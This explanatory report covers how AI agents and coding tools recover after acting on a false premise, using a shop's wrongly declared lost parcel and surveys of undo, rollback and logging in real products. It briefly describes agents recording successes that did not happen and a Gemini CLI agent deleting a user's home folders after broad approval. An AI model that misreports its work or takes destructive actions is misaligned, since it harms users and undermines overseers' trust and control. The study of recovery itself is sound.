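> **Correction from the operations desk, Tuesday 10:00.** Parcel 17 was never lost. The agent misread the carrier's page on Monday, and a scan from that afternoon shows the parcel in the carrier's depot. We checked the following at 9:50 today. The supplier still has our order for a replacement. Cancel it today for a fee of 10 euros; Wednesday is the last day to cancel. The customer has read our email about the loss, and nobody has sent a correction. Send one, then ask for our refund of 240 euros back, which the customer still has. Our database still lists order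 17 as lost, so change this to the carrier's current status. Leave the 40 orders with the other carrier, because the first carrier has suspended the route. Do not rely on the saved note that the first carrier loses parcels, because it came only from parcel 17. Mark each task as done only after checking that the change has taken effect.

The note in the agent's history gives the correct fact as well as the error, because a warning without the correct fact had no detectable effect in the experiments. It comes from staff rather than the agent, in case models correct other people's mistakes more readily than their own. It also lists what is still wrong in the world, since the truthful note helped mostly with the slot it named.

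The last line helps prevent the agent from recording a success that didn't happen. If the agent writes "replacement cancelled" when it sends the request and the supplier then refuses, the agent will probably leave the order alone in its next session until it is too late to cancel. A program could reduce this risk by updating each line with the current status from the supplier, the payment service and the database before the agent reads it.

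Even a good note may not remove the old belief entirely. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes tests of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on TruthfulQA benchmark questions that it could answer correctly in a clean conversation. Once a user had pressed it to accept a wrong answer, it got 85% of these questions wrong, even after an ordinary reset. Larger models may well do better, but the shop should still make the agent check the parcel's status before any further payment.

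Once staff have confirmed every repair, the agent no longer needs the full record of Monday in its history, and a short summary should be enough. The shop should keep the full record elsewhere as evidence and to answer later questions.

### Separating truth from presentation

Two of the four combinations that would show why the truthful note helped are missing:

| | Separate note | Edit to the agent's own action |
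|---|---|---|
| True | 66% recovery | Not tested |
| False | Not tested | 44% recovery |

The first two conditions Pakhomov and colleagues would add are a false note and a true edit. In the false note, the model would read that the slot already held the right value. The true edit would change the agent's own entry to show that it had set the wrong value, what the right one was, and that nobody had fixed it yet. If truth matters, the false note should lower recovery and the true edit should raise it. If presentation matters more, both notes should do better than both edits. Pakhomov and colleagues would also repeat the AppWorld test with receipts of matching content.

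For the shop, researchers should also vary how much the note covers. One version would include only the fact that parcel 17 was never lost, and another would list every effect, as the note above does. The short version is much easier to write because nobody has to trace what rested on P. If agents repaired as much with it as with the full list, the shop would have far less need to record dependencies.

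## How recovery has worked in real use

Researchers ran nearly all the tests of these repair methods in settings they built themselves, often on cases they wrote. A company's agent has messier records, and customers, suppliers and colleagues keep acting while someone repairs its mistakes. There is little public evidence about recovery under those conditions, and it is mostly complaints.

### A count of public reports

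*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews the public record on 50 systems up to 9 November 2026. Of these, 38 are products, made up of 26 coding agents and 12 platforms for long-running agents. The other 12 are research systems that propose ways to make agents recover or run more reliably.

For each system, the study looked for eight recovery mechanisms and graded the strongest evidence for each one:

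- nothing found;
- described in documentation;
- demonstrated in an example or test;
- measured in a paper or benchmark;
- used in a real run by someone identifiable.

At the top level, it also recorded whether the run had recovered. Hapuarachchi fixed the scale and the rules before the search began, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, graded all 50 systems separately and chose the same level in 298 of 400 cases. Models also settled the disagreements. Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against the evidence, but no second person did. Hapuarachchi is a co-author of RAC, one of the research systems, but graded it only from public sources.

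The study found 128 reports of real use, all about the 38 products. Of these, 19 describe full recovery, 54 partial recovery and 45 failure. The outcome is unclear in the other 10.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |
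| Compensation | 0 | 0 |

Some users could resume a session only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, and others found that their sessions had resumed without their settings. Human approval had mixed results. Some people stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop, but one Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" to get past a stalled installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders.

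Logs did best, with no outright failures. They don't restore anything themselves, but they helped because a person could read them, work out what had gone wrong and make the repair. So the shop has good reason to keep a full record of its agent's actions, even if no program can use it to make repairs.

### Why these are not failure rates

For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is GitHub tickets, where people report bugs. Someone whose undo worked has little reason to open a ticket, so these reports don't show that rollback works once in 15 attempts.

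The study also records at most one outcome per mechanism for each product, so a product whose undo had worked a million times and failed once could have the same entry as one whose undo had never worked. Comparisons between mechanisms are a little more reliable, but they assume that people report each kind of success and failure equally often. They may not, because a user who finds nothing helpful in a log may not think of that as a bug to report.

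The counts also don't separate out cases where the agent acted on a false belief. A session that crashed is counted the same way, although it may only need to be restored to its last good state.

The tickets are more useful as descriptions of how recovery fails. In two of them, undo worked as designed, but the user still didn't get what they needed.

### Aider: undo removed too much

A user of Aider, a command-line coding agent, ran its undo command to remove a bad edit. The command also removed the user's own work, which they hadn't yet committed to Git.

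Aider commits any changes the user has already made to a file before it edits that file, according to its documentation page *Git integration*. This keeps the user's changes separate from Aider's, but it can't cover work the user does afterwards. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, which compares several agents' source code, reports that Aider also refuses to undo an edit if the affected files contain uncommitted changes.

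OpenAI's coding agent Codex took the opposite approach to Aider in the version that OpenOxide examined. Its undo command overwrote whatever the user had changed since the agent's turn, and the developers had written a test to ensure this. Aider's rule may leave the agent's mistake in place until the user sorts out the files, while Codex's rule removes the user's work along with the mistake. OpenOxide sees no good solution unless the program tracks who made each change.

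### Kilo Code: undo left too much

A user of another coding agent, Kilo Code, found that its revert command had undone the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents. Kilo Code's *Checkpoints* explains that the command goes through the messages after the chosen point, lists the files that changed and restores them. The files the subagents edited were presumably missing from that list.

A partial rollback can be worse than none. Suppose the main agent renames a function and its subagents update every file that uses it. If the user reverts only the main agent's work, those files will refer to a function that no longer exists.

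The agent may miss the leftover edits too, because the command also hides the later messages and deletes them once the user sends a new one. The agent then continues from a record that omits the work, though some of it is still in the files. Pakhomov and colleagues found that models did worse when a record reported no change but the database contained one. Kilo Code warns users that if snapshots are off, reverting rewinds the conversation but leaves all the agent's file changes in place.

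More than one product has this gap. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports the same behaviour, and the reply calls it a known issue and recommends using Git instead. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code has the same limit.

Undo can also be incomplete after an interruption. OpenCode, another coding agent, takes its closing snapshot only when a step finishes cleanly, and according to its documentation, changes from an interrupted step may remain after an undo. A user who sees an agent deleting the wrong files will probably interrupt it, and undo may then fail to restore some of those files.

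Git is the usual fallback, but it has limits too. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports that a command damaged about 54 files and that undo had no visible effect. The user recovered the files from Git but lost uncommitted work.

### No product compensates for outside effects

All these cases concern files on the user's own machine. Hapuarachchi found that none of the 38 products offered compensation for effects elsewhere. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up after a failed step but reverse only the program's own writes, not the agent's actions in other systems.

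Products mostly try to prevent such effects. Of the 38, 37 document human approval, and the same number document sandboxing. Beyond that, they restore local files. OpenCode warns users that undo doesn't reverse a shell command's changes to databases, services or network resources. A shop that built its support agent on one of these products would have to write its own procedures for taking back a refund or cancelling an order.

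Of the 12 research systems, six at least describe compensation, and experiments have measured it in three. Hapuarachchi counted 56 recovery guarantees across these systems, 12 of which had a formal definition or proof, but found no public report of anyone relying on any of these guarantees in practice. AgentScope was the only research system with evidence of real use, but it is a general framework for building agents rather than a recovery system, and the evidence came from its own vendor.

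### Rollback is rare in research too

The survey by Ding and colleagues suggests that researchers have not solved recovery either. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback.

The figure of 27 is approximate. A second coder checked part of the collection, and the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. The figure also combines three different abilities: restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The shop needs the last of these for its refund, and it is the rarest. Even if the true total were several times larger, rollback would remain far less common than retrieval.

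Benchmarks give researchers little reason to work on recovery. Ding and colleagues point out that the tool-use benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an action was correct, but not whether an agent can trace and undo an action it took on stale information. An agent that refunds a customer by mistake fails the task and gets no credit for discovering the error and recovering the money.

Ding and colleagues, whose search ended in June 2026, also found no work in their collection that reported how often recovery succeeded after bad data entered an agent's state, or what resources it required. Wang and colleagues did report recovery rates from their tests of dependency-guided repair, but for wrong answers in a conversation, not for payments or orders.

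### Untested methods or untried ones?

On one reading of this record, the research methods are unproven and might fail in real use. Some did poorly even in their developers' own tests, as RAC did with its group booking. A shop may also lack the complete links and cooperative suppliers that a benchmark can provide.

Alternatively, the methods might work well but not have been tried in products. Most of the research systems are very recent, so developers have had little time to adopt them. The lack of public reports also doesn't show that nobody uses compensation. A company that had written its own routine for reversing an agent's refunds would have no reason to describe it in a public bug tracker, and Hapuarachchi's grades cover only what a limited search could find.

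The record is consistent with both readings. None of the products offered compensation, so the poor results for undo don't count against it or show that it would have done better. The second reading is the more natural explanation for the lack of reports, but even if it is correct, a shop can't be sure that the methods would work.

### What field evidence would decide it

Hapuarachchi argues that researchers should get their methods into an existing product and collect reports from its users, rather than run another benchmark. Product developers should measure how well their own recovery features work.

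A decisive trial would need to count every attempt at recovery, not only those that led to a complaint. It could involve several shops that use the same support agent. Whenever a premise proved false, a program would randomly assign the case to one of two methods. In one group, staff would make the repairs by hand, using a full log of what the agent did. In the other, they would also get a list of the actions that rested on the premise and a prepared compensating action for each. Logs have the best track record in real use, so the fair comparison is with a competent person who has a good log, not with a shop that has nothing.

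Researchers would then check with the customers, suppliers and databases themselves and record

- how many unjustified effects were still in place;
- how many justified ones the repair had reversed;
- how much money the shop recovered, and how much staff time it took;
- whether any payment or order had gone through twice.

Duplicate requests need particular attention after a rollback. Ding and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent may word its request slightly differently the second time, so the outside service treats it as new.

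If the second group did clearly better, products would have been missing something useful. If it did no better, missing links would point to a problem with recording dependencies, and wrong cancellations to a problem with the model or the compensation code. If suppliers had refused, better software might not have helped.

If staff with a log fully repaired half of their cases and the new method repaired 80%, such a trial would need about 40 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A shop that discovered ten false premises a month would take eight months to supply all 80 cases, so it would make sense for several shops to pool their results.

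The trial would still miss any false premise that nobody noticed. The shops could estimate how many there were by asking the carrier what happened to each parcel in a random sample of the agent's old loss reports.
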